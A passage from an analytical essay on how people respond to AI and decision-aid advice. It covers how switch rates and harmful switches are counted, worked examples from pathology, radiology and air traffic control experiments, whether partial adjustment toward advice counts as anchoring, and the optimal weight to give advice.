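### Counting switches

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the number of switches divided by the number of cases where the person and the system initially disagreed. Its agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the system's, including those that matched from the start.

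Suppose people judge 1,000 cases with an aid that is wrong on 200 of them. Their initial answer is right in 150 of those 200 cases, and in 45 of those 150 they make a harmful switch to the aid's wrong answer. In the other 800 cases, their initial answer is wrong in 200, and they switch to the aid's correct answer in 100 of those. Nobody switches away from an answer that matches the aid's.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
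|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 795 / 1,000 | 79.5% |
| Switch fraction | 145 / 350 | 41.4% |
| Harmful switches, where one was possible | 45 / 150 | 30.0% |
| Harmful switches, where the advice was wrong | 45 / 200 | 22.5% |
| Harmful switches, all cases | 45 / 1,000 | 4.5% |

A hospital that wants to know how much harm to expect needs the 4.5 per cent. The 30 per cent describes how people respond when a wrong aid contradicts them. If a better aid were wrong on only 50 of 1,000 cases and people responded to it in the same way, they would make about 11 harmful switches, or 1.1 per cent of all cases, but the rate among cases where a harmful switch was possible would still be 30 per cent.

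Published rates of accepting AI advice use different denominators. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants judged transcripts for lies and could switch to an AI's guess. They switched in about 24 per cent of transcripts when they did not know the AI's quality and in 18 per cent when they did. If they had initially disagreed with the AI on half of the transcripts, the switching rates among disagreements would be twice as high. Shaw and Nave's acceptance rate of 73.2 per cent covers only people who had opened the chat.

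These switch rates do not show whether the advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI, 20 of which collected answers in sequence. The review excluded several others that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, because such measures do not separate good uses of advice from bad ones.

On questions with more than two options, a person may start with one wrong answer and switch to a different wrong answer from the AI. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which used questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, counts this as over-reliance. It is not a harmful switch, because the person's first answer was already wrong.

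### Crossing a cut-off

Suppose a pathologist initially estimates that 22 per cent of the cells on a slide are cancerous, and the software shows 36. With a weight on advice of 0.5, the final answer is 29. By the 25 per cent rule the pathologist has switched from "too little tumour" to "enough", although 29 is exactly halfway between the two figures. The weight that a person must give the advice in order to switch is:

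weight needed = (cut-off − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

The next table applies this to four pathologists who see the same 36 and all move halfway towards it.

| Initial estimate | Weight needed to switch | Final answer | Switched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.21 | 29 | yes |
| 16 | 0.45 | 26 | yes |
| 10 | 0.58 | 23 | no |
| 5 | 0.65 | 20.5 | no |

All four gave the advice the same weight, but counting switches would make it look as if two followed it and two ignored it. Anyone who adopted the advised figure of 36 would have switched from any of these starting points.

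The same problem arises when an aid displays only a verdict. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a yes-or-no answer as a cut-off on continuous evidence, so that a person says yes as soon as the evidence favours it. A pathologist might be 60 per cent sure that a sample falls below the limit, which means odds of 3 to 2. The software's verdict of "above" justifies odds of 4 to 1, but the pathologist gives it half its proper weight, which reduces the odds to 2 to 1. The combined odds are 4 to 3 for "above", so the pathologist switches and is 57 per cent sure of the new answer. A colleague who was 80 per cent sure of "below" and gave the verdict the same weight would keep that answer but be only 67 per cent sure of it.

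In the lie-detection experiment, participants switched less often the more confident they were in their own guess. Partial adjustment would produce this pattern because confident people start further from the cut-off. But the pattern would also appear if confident people decline advice more often, so it doesn't favour either explanation.

Varying the size of the software's error would be more informative. A pathologist who starts at 10 and moves halfway to the software's figure ends at 23, below the cut-off, when the software shows 36, but at 50, above the cut-off, when it shows 90. Partial adjusters should therefore switch more often as the software's error grows. Adopters should switch equally often at both figures, unless the higher one makes them suspicious.

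*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a yes-or-no score hiding an intermediate answer. Eight pathologists graded 115 slides of larynx tissue with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. The four grades were normal tissue, low-grade abnormality, high-grade abnormality and invasive cancer. The AI missed the cancer on 6 of the 39 cancer slides. Pathologists using the AI also missed it in 19 of their 48 readings of those six slides (40 per cent), compared with about 6 per cent of readings where the AI was right.

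One specialist rejected the AI's low-grade rating of a cancer slide and chose high-grade, which lies between that rating and the truth. Two less experienced pathologists followed the AI and answered low-grade or normal. If the question is whether there is cancer, all three made the same error. However, the specialist may have chosen the same grade without the AI. The six slides were hard to read, and apparently only 5 of the 19 mistaken readings came from pathologists who had recognised the cancer without help.

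### Harmful switches in the pathology experiment

In the experiment on tumour cell estimates, Rosbach and colleagues found 67 cases in which a pathologist's unaided estimate and the software's figure were on opposite sides of the 25 per cent cut-off, but the aided estimate was on the software's side. The software was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. Those 38 harmful switches are about 7 per cent of the 560 aided estimates.

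Rosbach and colleagues conclude that participants were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their initial estimates. Whether that is right depends on how often participants and the software disagreed about the cut-off, which the researchers do not report. If they disagreed 100 times, participants switched to the software's answer in two-thirds of those cases, but if they disagreed 250 times, the share was only about a quarter.

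The rate of harmful switches also depends on how many were possible. A harmful switch could occur only if the software was on the wrong side of the cut-off and the pathologist's unaided estimate was on the right side. If the software was on the wrong side for ten of the 20 images, the 28 participants had at most 280 opportunities for a harmful switch, and the rate was at least 14 per cent. If it was on the wrong side for four images, they had at most 112 opportunities, and the rate was at least 34 per cent. The researchers have published the individual estimates, so others could calculate the true rate.

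They also note that their 7 per cent falls within the 6 to 11 per cent range reported in a 2012 review of studies from other medical fields. If those rates are also shares of all cases, the similarity may reflect how often the aids were wrong more than how people responded to them.

The software can have considerable influence even when the rate of harmful switches is low. At the average weight of 0.44, which may be inflated, a pathologist who starts at 10 and sees 36 from the software ends at about 21. That doubles the estimate but does not count as a switch.

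Most of the harmful switches look like partial movements. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, an earlier paper on the same data, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) calculated the normalised ratio for the 38 cases alone. It averaged 0.62, where 1 means exact adoption, with a standard deviation of 0.29, apparently across individual cases. If 23 cases had scored 1 and the other 15 had scored 0, the average would be similar but the standard deviation would be about 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.29, at most 14 of the 38 can have scored exactly 1, and no more than about half can have scored 0.9 or higher. Rounding can therefore explain only some of the answers that missed the software's figure.

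The ratio was higher among harmful switches than the 0.51 for all aided estimates, but this does not show that people followed wrong advice more closely. Small movements rarely cross the cut-off, so the people who crossed it tended to be those who moved further.

A count of switches also doesn't show how large the final errors were. After the 19 harmful switches made under the countdown, the final answers were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 points after the 19 made without it. Rosbach and colleagues infer that time pressure makes these errors more severe. They may be right, but the errors varied widely within each group of 19, and a difference of 8 points could easily be due to chance.

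### When only confidence changes

Advice can also influence a person without changing their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents rated mammograms of 223 breasts on the BI-RADS scale and gave their confidence in each rating from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they reassessed the same images when they could also see the AI's findings and their own earlier ratings, producing 2,230 pairs of readings.

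| What counts as a change | Readings | Share of all readings |
|---|---|---|
| Category or confidence | 541 | 24.3% |
| Category | 216 | 9.7% |
| Category, crossing the line between 2 and 3 | 145 | 6.5% |
| Category, crossing the line between 3 and 4 | 96 | 4.3% |

The line between categories 3 and 4 matters most to patients, because doctors consider a biopsy from category 4 upwards. But a yes-or-no score based on that line would miss more than half of the changes in category and every change that was only in confidence.

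In 325 readings, residents kept the category and changed only their confidence. Most of these changes must have been increases, because confidence rose in 372 readings overall and fell in 57. Like the students who saw advice close to their own estimates of airline distances, residents could become surer of a wrong answer without switching. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) accounts for this by measuring confidence changes separately for people who kept their answer after the AI agreed and people who kept it after the AI disagreed.

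Residents had to choose one of three reasons for each change. When they changed the category, they said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked (79), that they trusted the AI over their initial judgment (70), or that they had another or an unclear reason (67). When they changed only their confidence, they chose trust in the AI over their initial judgment in 271 of 325 cases. They had kept their initial judgment in these cases, so many may have chosen that reason because they felt reassured, not because they deferred to the AI. No other option described reassurance better.

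The residents who said the AI had shown them something presumably looked at the image again, so their new category may be their own judgment. Those who trusted the AI over themselves came closer to adopting its advice. But the AI gave one of four levels of suspicion, not a BI-RADS category, so they had no exact answer to copy.

Cîrlig and colleagues compared the ratings with those of two expert radiologists. Of the 216 changes in category, 131 moved the rating closer to the experts', 80 moved it further away and 5 left it as far away as before. The 80 harmful changes made up 37 per cent of the changes and 3.6 per cent of all readings. The researchers did not plant wrong advice, so it is unclear how many of the 80 followed an AI error.

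Residents changed their category in 27 per cent of readings where their initial confidence was 2, and in 3.6 per cent where it was 5. Changes were common where residents were unsure, as in the lie-detection experiment.

### Radiographers who changed their minds

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, studied 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant judged three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21. They decided whether each image showed an abnormality, saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and answered again. After the last image, they saw the AI's diagnosis for the whole examination and its percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

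Students said the heatmap had changed their mind 23.5 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent for qualified radiographers. After the AI's diagnosis, the figures were 32.7 and 19.3 per cent. In a further 27.0 per cent of responses, students said the diagnosis had made them reconsider without changing their mind, compared with 12.9 per cent for the qualified group. Rainey and colleagues separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong only for accuracy, not for these reports.

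| Participants | AI's diagnosis | Correct before AI | Correct after AI's diagnosis | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | correct | 44.3% | 57.3% | +13.0 |
| Students | wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| Qualified | correct | 50.5% | 65.2% | +14.7 |
| Qualified | wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 |

Students lost about twice as much accuracy as qualified radiographers when the AI was wrong. But the experiment was small, and the researchers found a statistically significant change only when the AI's diagnosis was correct.

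Accuracy before and after advice does not reveal how many people switched. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* gives the relation for two-way answers:

switching rate = share correct alone + share correct with AI − 2 × share correct both times

Among students given a wrong AI diagnosis, 59.0 per cent were correct before seeing it and 49.4 per cent were correct afterwards. If 49.4 per cent were correct both times, only 9.6 per cent switched, all from a correct answer to a wrong one. If 40 per cent were correct both times, 28.4 per cent switched: 19.0 per cent gave up a correct answer and 9.4 per cent corrected a wrong one. Accuracy falls by 9.6 percentage points in both cases.

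The formula also assumes that people answer the same question twice. In this experiment the initial answers were about single images and the final answer was about the whole examination, so some of the gain with a correct AI may have come from seeing all the images. That benefit would also make a wrong AI look less harmful than it was. Participants judged each whole examination just before they saw the AI's diagnosis, but the researchers left those answers out of the analysis. Using them would give a better comparison, though participants had already seen the heatmaps by then.

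Specialists may switch much less. In *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, a companion study of radiographers trained to write diagnostic reports, participants said they would change their minds in only two instances.

### Switches people make without advice

Random variation between two looks at the same slide, which can inflate the weight on advice, can also produce switches. Suppose a slide has a true tumour share of 18 per cent, and each unaided estimate misses it by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 76 per cent of first estimates fall below the cut-off, and about 24 per cent of second estimates fall above it. If the errors are independent, about 18 per cent of pathologists go from a correct answer to a wrong one by chance. If the software showed 60 per cent for that slide, these pathologists would all be counted as making harmful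 switches, even if they had ignored it.

With 28 participants, this is about five switches per slide. It would take seven or eight such slides to produce all 38 harmful switches in the pathology experiment. The 20 images covered a broad range of tumour shares, so it is unlikely that so many were this close to the cut-off and also had a software figure on the wrong side. Chance probably accounts for some of the 38 switches, but not all.

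As with error proximity, a control group is needed, but here the group judges the same cases twice without advice, after the same interval. If 30 per cent of people with a correct initial answer switch after seeing wrong advice, and 8 per cent of the control group do so without it, the advice accounts for about 22 percentage points. Cîrlig and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such group. Their residents could see their own earlier ratings, which probably made unprompted changes rarer than in the pathology experiment.

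Without a control group, switches from wrong to right give a rough check on how many switches from right to wrong are due to chance. If people would be equally accurate on both looks without advice, chance should produce as many switches in one direction as in the other. In cases where the advice was wrong, subtracting the wrong-to-right switches from the right-to-wrong ones therefore estimates the effect of the advice, and the difference equals the fall in accuracy. The net figures in the radiography experiment have this advantage, although practice could improve accuracy on the second look and hide some of the harm.

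When the AI reported no findings, the residents lowered the category in 67 readings and raised it in 12. When it reported high suspicion, they raised the category in 63 readings and lowered it in 3. Only 15 changes went against the AI, which suggests that unprompted changes were uncommon and that most of the 130 changes in its direction were responses to it. This comparison is approximate, because some residents who would otherwise have moved against the AI may have held back after seeing its result.

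People whose initial answer matches the AI's are a less reliable baseline than people who take a second look without advice, because the AI's agreement gives them a reason to keep their answer. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, these participants rarely switched.

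## Whether moving partway to the advice is anchoring

A pathologist whose own estimate was 20 and who reports 36 after the software advises 60 may have moved up from 20 or down from 60. The weight on advice is the same either way, but the advice was the anchor only if they started from 60. If they started from 20, any anchor was their own estimate.

When the software is wrong, what would reduce the error depends on where the pathologist starts. Someone who starts from 60 gets closer to the truth with each correction, so extra time and effort should help. Someone who starts from 20 gets further from the truth with each step towards 60, so a small adjustment limits the error, and encouraging them to take the software more seriously would increase it.

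Judgment-first experiments record only how far people move from their own estimate. Someone who wrote down 20 before seeing the advice of 60 may start afresh from 60 and work back, but the answer would look the same as one reached by moving up from 20. A researcher could describe the same answer as anchoring on the advice, with a weight of 0.4, or as anchoring on one's own estimate, with a weight of 0.6. There is also doubt about whether people adjust from anchors as the theory says. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports in its subtitle no evidence that people move away from an anchor in a single direction.

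### A person's own estimate as the anchor

In *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, Lee, Woo and colleagues treat the initial estimate as the anchor. In their example, a manager values a company at $300 million, an AI suggests $320 million, and the manager settles on $315 million.

In two experiments, business students in South Korea rated the credit of 30 companies on a 20-category scale. The first had 122 participants. The second had 135, who also saw each company's rating from the previous year. After each initial rating, participants saw an AI's rating, which typically missed the true one by about 2.5 categories. The AI was more accurate than the participants overall, and the researchers did not introduce its errors on purpose.

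Participants could change a rating only after answering "Yes" when asked whether they would accept the AI's advice and change their estimate. They accepted in 2,520 of 7,710 cases, about a third. When the AI's rating was further from their own, they accepted more often but moved a smaller share of the distance. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the initial estimate remains a strong anchor even after people agree to change it.

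The rating scale may explain part of the pattern. A person whose rating is one category from the AI's can move towards it only by adopting it. Partial movement is possible only at a distance of two categories or more, so the average share would fall with distance even if nobody were anchored. The fall was also small, at about 0.002 per extra category of distance in the first experiment and about 0.014 in the second.

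People may stay near an initial estimate for reasons other than anchoring. For example, a student who has analysed a company's accounts may trust that analysis. Lee and colleagues did not measure confidence and suggest that future studies should. For about half of the participants, the AI also used their initial estimates as one of its inputs, so some of its advice was already shifted towards those estimates.

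### Judging before or after the advice

Researchers can test the effect of starting from the advice only if some participants see it before they judge. In five studies, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared people who saw the advice first with people who judged first and then revised. Those who saw the advice first adjusted away from it and gave fewer estimates close to it.

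According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, a summary of the same research, people who judged before seeing advice were more accurate and less influenced by bad advice than people who saw the advice first. Both groups did better than people who had no advice. The results fit the idea that people who see advice first start from it and then adjust. Adjusting away from a good number adds error, and adjusting too little from a bad one leaves much of its error in place.

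In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested both orders with deliberately wrong advice. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They believed an AI was helping them, but the researchers had written its verdicts, which were always "high" or "low". The verdict agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

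One group saw the AI's verdict, confirmed or modified it, and then gave a judgment with the verdict off the screen. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the verdict and confirmed or modified it. The table shows how many people gave the correct rating in the third case.

| Group | Own judgment, verdict off the screen | Answer with the wrong verdict on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Judged first (74 people) | 66.2% | 43.2% |
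| Saw the AI first (76 people) | 36.8% | 34.2% |

Seeing the AI's wrong verdict before judging cut people's accuracy by almost half. But judging first gave little lasting protection, because accuracy in that group fell by 23 percentage points once the verdict appeared. Final accuracy was 43.2 per cent for people who judged first and 34.2 per cent for those who saw the verdict first, a difference that was not statistically significant.

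The three-point scale allows a partial adjustment, and most of the wrong answers were of that kind. Of the 150 people, 58 gave the correct rating and 25 ended up with the AI's verdict, including 10 who had judged first. The other 67, almost three-quarters of the 92 who answered wrongly, must have chosen "medium".

A "medium" rating could also mean that the person did not know what to think, and Agudo and colleagues included the option partly to detect such people. But some participants clearly had a view and moved away from it. Of those who judged before seeing the AI's advice, 49 were correct at first and 32 afterwards, so at least 17 gave up a correct answer. At most 10 of them can have adopted the AI's verdict, so at least 7 moved from their own judgment to "medium", partway towards the advice.

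Agudo and colleagues suggest that the AI's verdict acted as an anchor for people who saw it before giving their own judgment. It may have, but those people had already read the witness statements and could have formed an opinion before the verdict appeared. The experiment shows that the order matters, but not where either group started. Showing the verdict before the evidence would be a stricter test of anchoring.

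In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers judged nine defendants, giving their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of the three ratings. The AI's verdict was wrong for three of the defendants.

| Witnesses in the three wrong cases suggested | Mean rating, judged first | Mean rating, saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Innocence | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Guilt | 79.8 | 70.8 |

The wrong verdict moved the average by 9 or 10 points, roughly a sixth of the distance between the ratings for innocence and guilt. Ratings also varied more among people who had seen the verdict. When the witnesses suggested innocence, the standard deviation was 22.5 for people who had seen it and 15.2 for people who judged first. The verdict therefore seems to have moved some people a long way and others hardly at all, so a small shift was less typical than the average implies.

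The two groups again gave similar answers when the AI's verdict was on the screen. Among participants who judged first, 31.3 per cent were right on all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw the AI's verdict first. The AI gave no number, so weight on advice cannot be calculated.

### Undercorrection as a yes-or-no answer

Some researchers use wording that suggests insufficient adjustment when they mean something different. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a suggested value, and participants judged whether the value was correct. They checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

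The researchers count an undercorrection each time a participant marks a wrong suggestion as correct, so the count doesn't measure how far anyone moved toward the advice. Half of the participants also had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, but a value partway between the suggestion and the right value would make no sense in this task. If the table gives 869 tonnes for 2019 and 533 for 2020, and the suggestion for 2020 is 869, a participant would either accept 869 or enter 533, not something in between such as 700.

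Participants rejected 82 per cent of suggestions with a misspelt or invented value, and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They rejected only 31 per cent when they had to apply the definitions in the instructions to see the mistake.

The low figure may reflect the difficulty of the rules more than the AI's influence. On one table, the AI's value was correct, but participants needed to know a technical distinction to see why, and only 21 per cent accepted it. People who were just following the AI would have accepted it along with the wrong values. No group worked without suggestions, so it is unclear how many participants would have chosen the same wrong values on their own.

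Beck and colleagues found that participants rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, when they had to type a correction. This reluctance to do extra work would occur whether or not the suggestion acted as an anchor. They also found that people with a favourable attitude to AI accepted more of its errors, which suggests that trust played a part.

### When a partial weight is reasonable

Calling movement towards advice a bias implies that people should have moved less. Whether they should have depends on how accurate they and their adviser are. Bednarik and Schultze give the best weight on advice as own variance / (own variance + advice variance). This weight minimises the variance of the combined answer's error, which is (1 − w)² × own variance + w² × advice variance when the advice gets a weight of w and the person's own estimate gets the rest.

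Suppose a pathologist's errors have a standard deviation of 15 points and the software's have a standard deviation of 10. The variances are 225 and 100, so the best weight on the software is 225/325, or 0.69. Answers combined with this weight have errors with a standard deviation of 8.3, lower than that of either source alone.

On the invented slide, where the initial estimate is 20 and the software figure is 60, that weight means the pathologist should report about 48. The true share is 18, so the answer is 30 points too high, and it is a commission error by the 25 per cent rule. Yet the pathologist used the method that gives the smallest errors over many slides. By the same formula, a colleague who reported 36 gave the software too little weight.

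Himmelstein and Budescu describe a mean weight of 0.2 to 0.3 as usual in advice experiments, which would also be far too low for this software. A weight of 0.25 is right only if the adviser's errors have a standard deviation about 1.7 times as large as one's own. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) find that people respond too little to AI mainly because they overestimate the precision of their own information, and less because they underestimate the AI. A pathologist whose errors have a standard deviation of 15 but who believes it is 5 would, by the formula, give the software a weight of only 25/125, or 0.2.

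The formula also assumes that the two sources make unrelated errors, which is often untrue. If cells that look like tumour cells mislead both the pathologist and the software, their errors will be correlated, and the best weight becomes:

weight on advice = (own variance − covariance) / (own variance + advice variance − 2 × covariance)

If the correlation in the example above is 0.5, the covariance is 75 and the best weight on the software rises from 0.69 to 0.86. At a correlation of two-thirds, the best weight is 1 because the pathologist's own estimate adds nothing to the software's. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), the benefit of an AI similarly depends on what it adds to the information a person already has.

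People may not allow for this overlap. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who found that radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight relative to their own and ignored the correlation between the two. If a radiologist and the AI are wrong in the same direction, their answers will be close together, and the agreement will look like confirmation.

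### The argument that following advice is not a bias

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, makes this objection to the student-grades experiments by Rastogi and colleagues. Any movement towards a number from a wheel of fortune is an error because the number contains no information about African countries, whereas an AI's prediction does contain information. Collins argues that participants, who expected the AI to be 85 per cent accurate, sensibly treated its predictions as strong evidence, and that the mistake was in what the researchers had told them.

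He also questions what a lack of bias would look like. In a second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, participants with an AI did better than those without one when the AI was right, but worse when it was wrong. To match the others when it was wrong, they would have had to ignore it completely in those cases, which they could not identify in advance. Collins observes that every change to the procedure that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow correct ones, so overall performance stayed much the same.

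He thinks people usually rely on good models too little. He reanalysed data from a forecasting experiment in which participants who chose to use a model could change ten of its forecasts, and found that their changes increased the error. His argument is persuasive for advice that looks as good as usual. It means that researchers cannot establish a bias from a rate of commission errors unless they also show that people had a reason to rely on the advice less.

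Despite this objection, people may sometimes anchor on advice. When psychologists gave people numbers described as useless advice, their estimates still moved towards those numbers, even though, as with the wheel of fortune, they had no good reason to move. Experiments with AI advice seldom include such a condition, so their results cannot separate any anchoring from the sensible use of information.

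### When a fixed weight is a mistake

A weight of 0.69 is the best choice for the software in the example only if the typical size of its errors is the same on every slide. Real software may work well on most slides and fail badly on a few. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 10 on 90% of slides and 40 on the other 10%. A pathologist who estimates 20 and sees 30 has no reason to suspect a failure. If the software shows 80, a failure is a much more likely explanation, and its figure deserves little weight. The table compares a pathologist who always uses 0.69 with one who takes possible failures into account.

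| Software shows | Answer with a fixed weight of 0.69 | Best weight, allowing for failures | Answer with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 0.66 | 27 |
| 60 | 48 | 0.54 | 42 |
| 80 | 62 | 0.23 | 34 |
| 100 | 75 | 0.13 | 30 |

The two pathologists agree when the software's figure is close to their own estimate. As the figure becomes more extreme, the fixed-weight answer keeps rising, while the other rises and then falls. Even the careful pathologist makes a commission error when the software shows 60, because a figure that far off could still be a normal mistake. Reporting 75 when the software shows 100 is harder to defend, because the pathologist's own estimate was a reason to doubt the software.

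People seem to give advice a nearly fixed weight, as the students did with advice far from their own estimates in the airline experiment by Schultze and colleagues. In the first credit-rating experiment, the share of the distance that people moved toward the advice also hardly varied. Neither experiment shows that people made an error, because they had little way to tell how good each piece of advice was.

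In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) describe a habit they call naive advice weighting, in which a person averages their own prediction with an algorithm's and uses the same weight every time, whether or not they know something useful that the algorithm doesn't. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. They tended to weight the advice this way, which increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

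A planner who always gives an algorithm's advice the same weight can rely on it too much in one case and too little in another. In a hypothetical example, an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products, and the planner gives its prediction a weight of 0.7 and their own guess a weight of 0.3. The planner knows about a promotion that should add 50 units to sales of the first product, so the best prediction is 150. The planner guesses 140 and answers 112, which is far too low. The planner knows nothing special about the second product, guesses 70 and answers 91, when the algorithm's 100 was the better prediction.

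This answers part of Collins's objection. The planner in the first case had information showing that the algorithm's prediction was too low, and a sensible person would have used it. The same is true of a pathologist who can see that the software has marked a patch of inflammation as tumour. But a participant in the student-grades experiment who could find no fault with the AI's prediction had no such reason to adjust it. The advice in the demand experiment was imperfect because it lacked information, not because the researchers had made it wrong throughout.

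Balakrishnan and colleagues also tried to break the habit. Showing people which features the algorithm used reduced prediction error by 25 per cent, even when the algorithm was a black box. In another experiment, the researchers discouraged averaging and had people use their private information only to decide how far to deviate from the algorithm, which reduced error by 34 per cent.

People who follow that instruction start from the advice and adjust it, which anchoring theorists say causes bias. Here it helped, because people had a specific reason for each adjustment and could judge its size. A pathologist who thinks that the inflamed patch accounts for 40 of the software's 60 points would subtract 40 and report 20. Averaging the software's 60 with an initial estimate of 20 would give 40, which still includes part of the software's mistake.

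## Response times, checking and the choice of mechanism

When a pathologist gives the same answer as the software, records of how long they took and what they looked at can help determine whether they examined the tissue, which the answer alone does not show. Psychologists have used both kinds of record to find out why people follow a wrong aid. Some fit mathematical models to the speed of thousands of quick decisions, and others log every piece of information a person opens before accepting the aid's answer.

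### How evidence builds up to an answer

Evidence accumulation models describe a quick decision as a race between possible answers. For example, when someone judges whether two aircraft on a screen will pass too close to each other, evidence for "conflict" and evidence for "no conflict" build up separately, and the person gives whichever answer reaches its threshold first. People who set higher thresholds answer more slowly and make fewer mistakes. The rate at which evidence builds up varies between decisions, so the wrong answer sometimes reaches its threshold first.

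Suppose each answer needs 2 units of evidence. The aircraft will miss each other, and evidence builds up at 1 unit per second for "no conflict" and 0.6 for "conflict". The person correctly answers "no conflict" after 2 seconds. The table shows what could happen if an aid wrongly advises "conflict". It leaves out the time it takes to see the screen and press a key.

| Effect of the wrong advice | "Conflict" ready after | "No conflict" ready after | Answer |
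|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 s | 2.0 s | correct, at 2.0 s |
| Slows evidence for "no conflict" to 0.7 | 3.3 s | 2.9 s | correct, at 2.9 s |
| Slows evidence for "no conflict" to 0.5 | 3.3 s | 4.0 s | wrong, at 3.3 s |
| Speeds evidence for "conflict" up to 1.2 | 1.7 s | 2.0 s | wrong, at 1.7 s |
| Gives "conflict" a head start of 0.9 units | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | wrong, at 1.8 s |

Modellers call the slowing "inhibition" and the speeding up "excitation". Inhibition cannot produce an answer by itself, because evidence from the screen still has to bring "conflict" to its threshold. Strong excitation can produce an answer even if the person has taken in almost nothing about the aircraft, so in such a model it would represent replacing one's own judgment with the advice. A head start is the nearest equivalent to anchoring on the advice, since the person begins partway to the advised answer and only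 then weighs the evidence.

Response times help to distinguish these mechanisms. Inhibition delays correct answers that go against the advice, and the errors it causes come late. Excitation and head starts cause early errors and would not be expected to slow correct answers.

### Wrong advice about aircraft

Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) fitted a model of this kind to data from a simulated air traffic control task in *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*. The 24 participants were students and members of the public. Each made 2,400 decisions over two days, with 8 seconds for each decision. They made half of the decisions alone and half with an aid that showed its advice beside the aircraft from the start of each decision. The aid was wrong on one decision in ten, picked at random, and each of these was matched with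 an unaided decision that had the same aircraft speeds and distances.

| Aid's verdict | Correct with the aid | Correct on matched decisions without it | Time for a correct answer with the aid | Time without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

The advice was certainly wrong, and participants also made matched decisions without advice, a comparison that many studies lack. They made errors on 27 per cent of the decisions where the aid was wrong and on 11 per cent of the matched decisions, so the aid accounts for about 16 of every 27 errors made with the wrong advice.

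Copying the aid's verdict should have been faster than working alone. Participants were no faster with the aid even when it was right, and when it was wrong they took almost half a second longer to answer correctly. In the fitted model, inhibition was 10 to 13 times as large as its uncertainty, and excitation only 2 to 3 times. The aid hardly changed the thresholds. Strickland and colleagues also tested a version of the model in which the advice could shift the thresholds, which is mathematically the same as giving the advised answer a head start, and found no support for it. This result counts against the idea that participants started from the aid's verdict and then moved away, at least for decisions that take about two seconds.

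Participants had good reason not to copy the aid. They earned one point for each correct answer and lost one for wrongly rejecting its advice, but lost nine for wrongly accepting it. Someone who always agreed with the aid would have finished each block of 600 decisions with zero points, gaining 540 from correct answers and losing 540 on the other 60. Because the aid was right 90% of the time, the best strategy under this scoring was to reject its advice whenever their own evidence favoured the other answer by more than 1.8 to 1. If all errors had carried the same penalty, the threshold would have been 9 to 1. The researchers did not reveal the exact penalties, but they warned participants that the penalty for accepting wrong advice would be substantially larger. They suggest that people might rely on excitation where mistakes carry smaller penalties or where the aid is clearly better than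 they are.

The answers may also have been slower because participants noticed that the aid disagreed with their impression and looked at the aircraft again. That second look would probably appear in the model as evidence building up slowly.

Strickland and colleagues found that participants who gained more accuracy when the aid was right also tended to lose more when it was wrong, with a correlation of 0.79. The participants who were readier to use good advice seem to have been readier to use bad advice too, perhaps because they could not easily tell the two apart.

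### When the aid drives the answer

A later study of the same task, *Automated decision aids* (2023), compared aids that were right 75 per cent and 95 per cent of the time. Both raised accuracy when right and caused more errors when wrong. Correct answers given against wrong advice were again slower than matched answers without an aid. The 75 per cent aid had smaller effects on choices and response times, and participants trusted it less.

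In the fitted model, advice from the less reliable aid mainly affected how participants processed their own evidence. Advice from the more reliable aid itself added evidence for the answer it recommended, so it could lead to a response more directly. This effect was stronger in participants who trusted the aid more.

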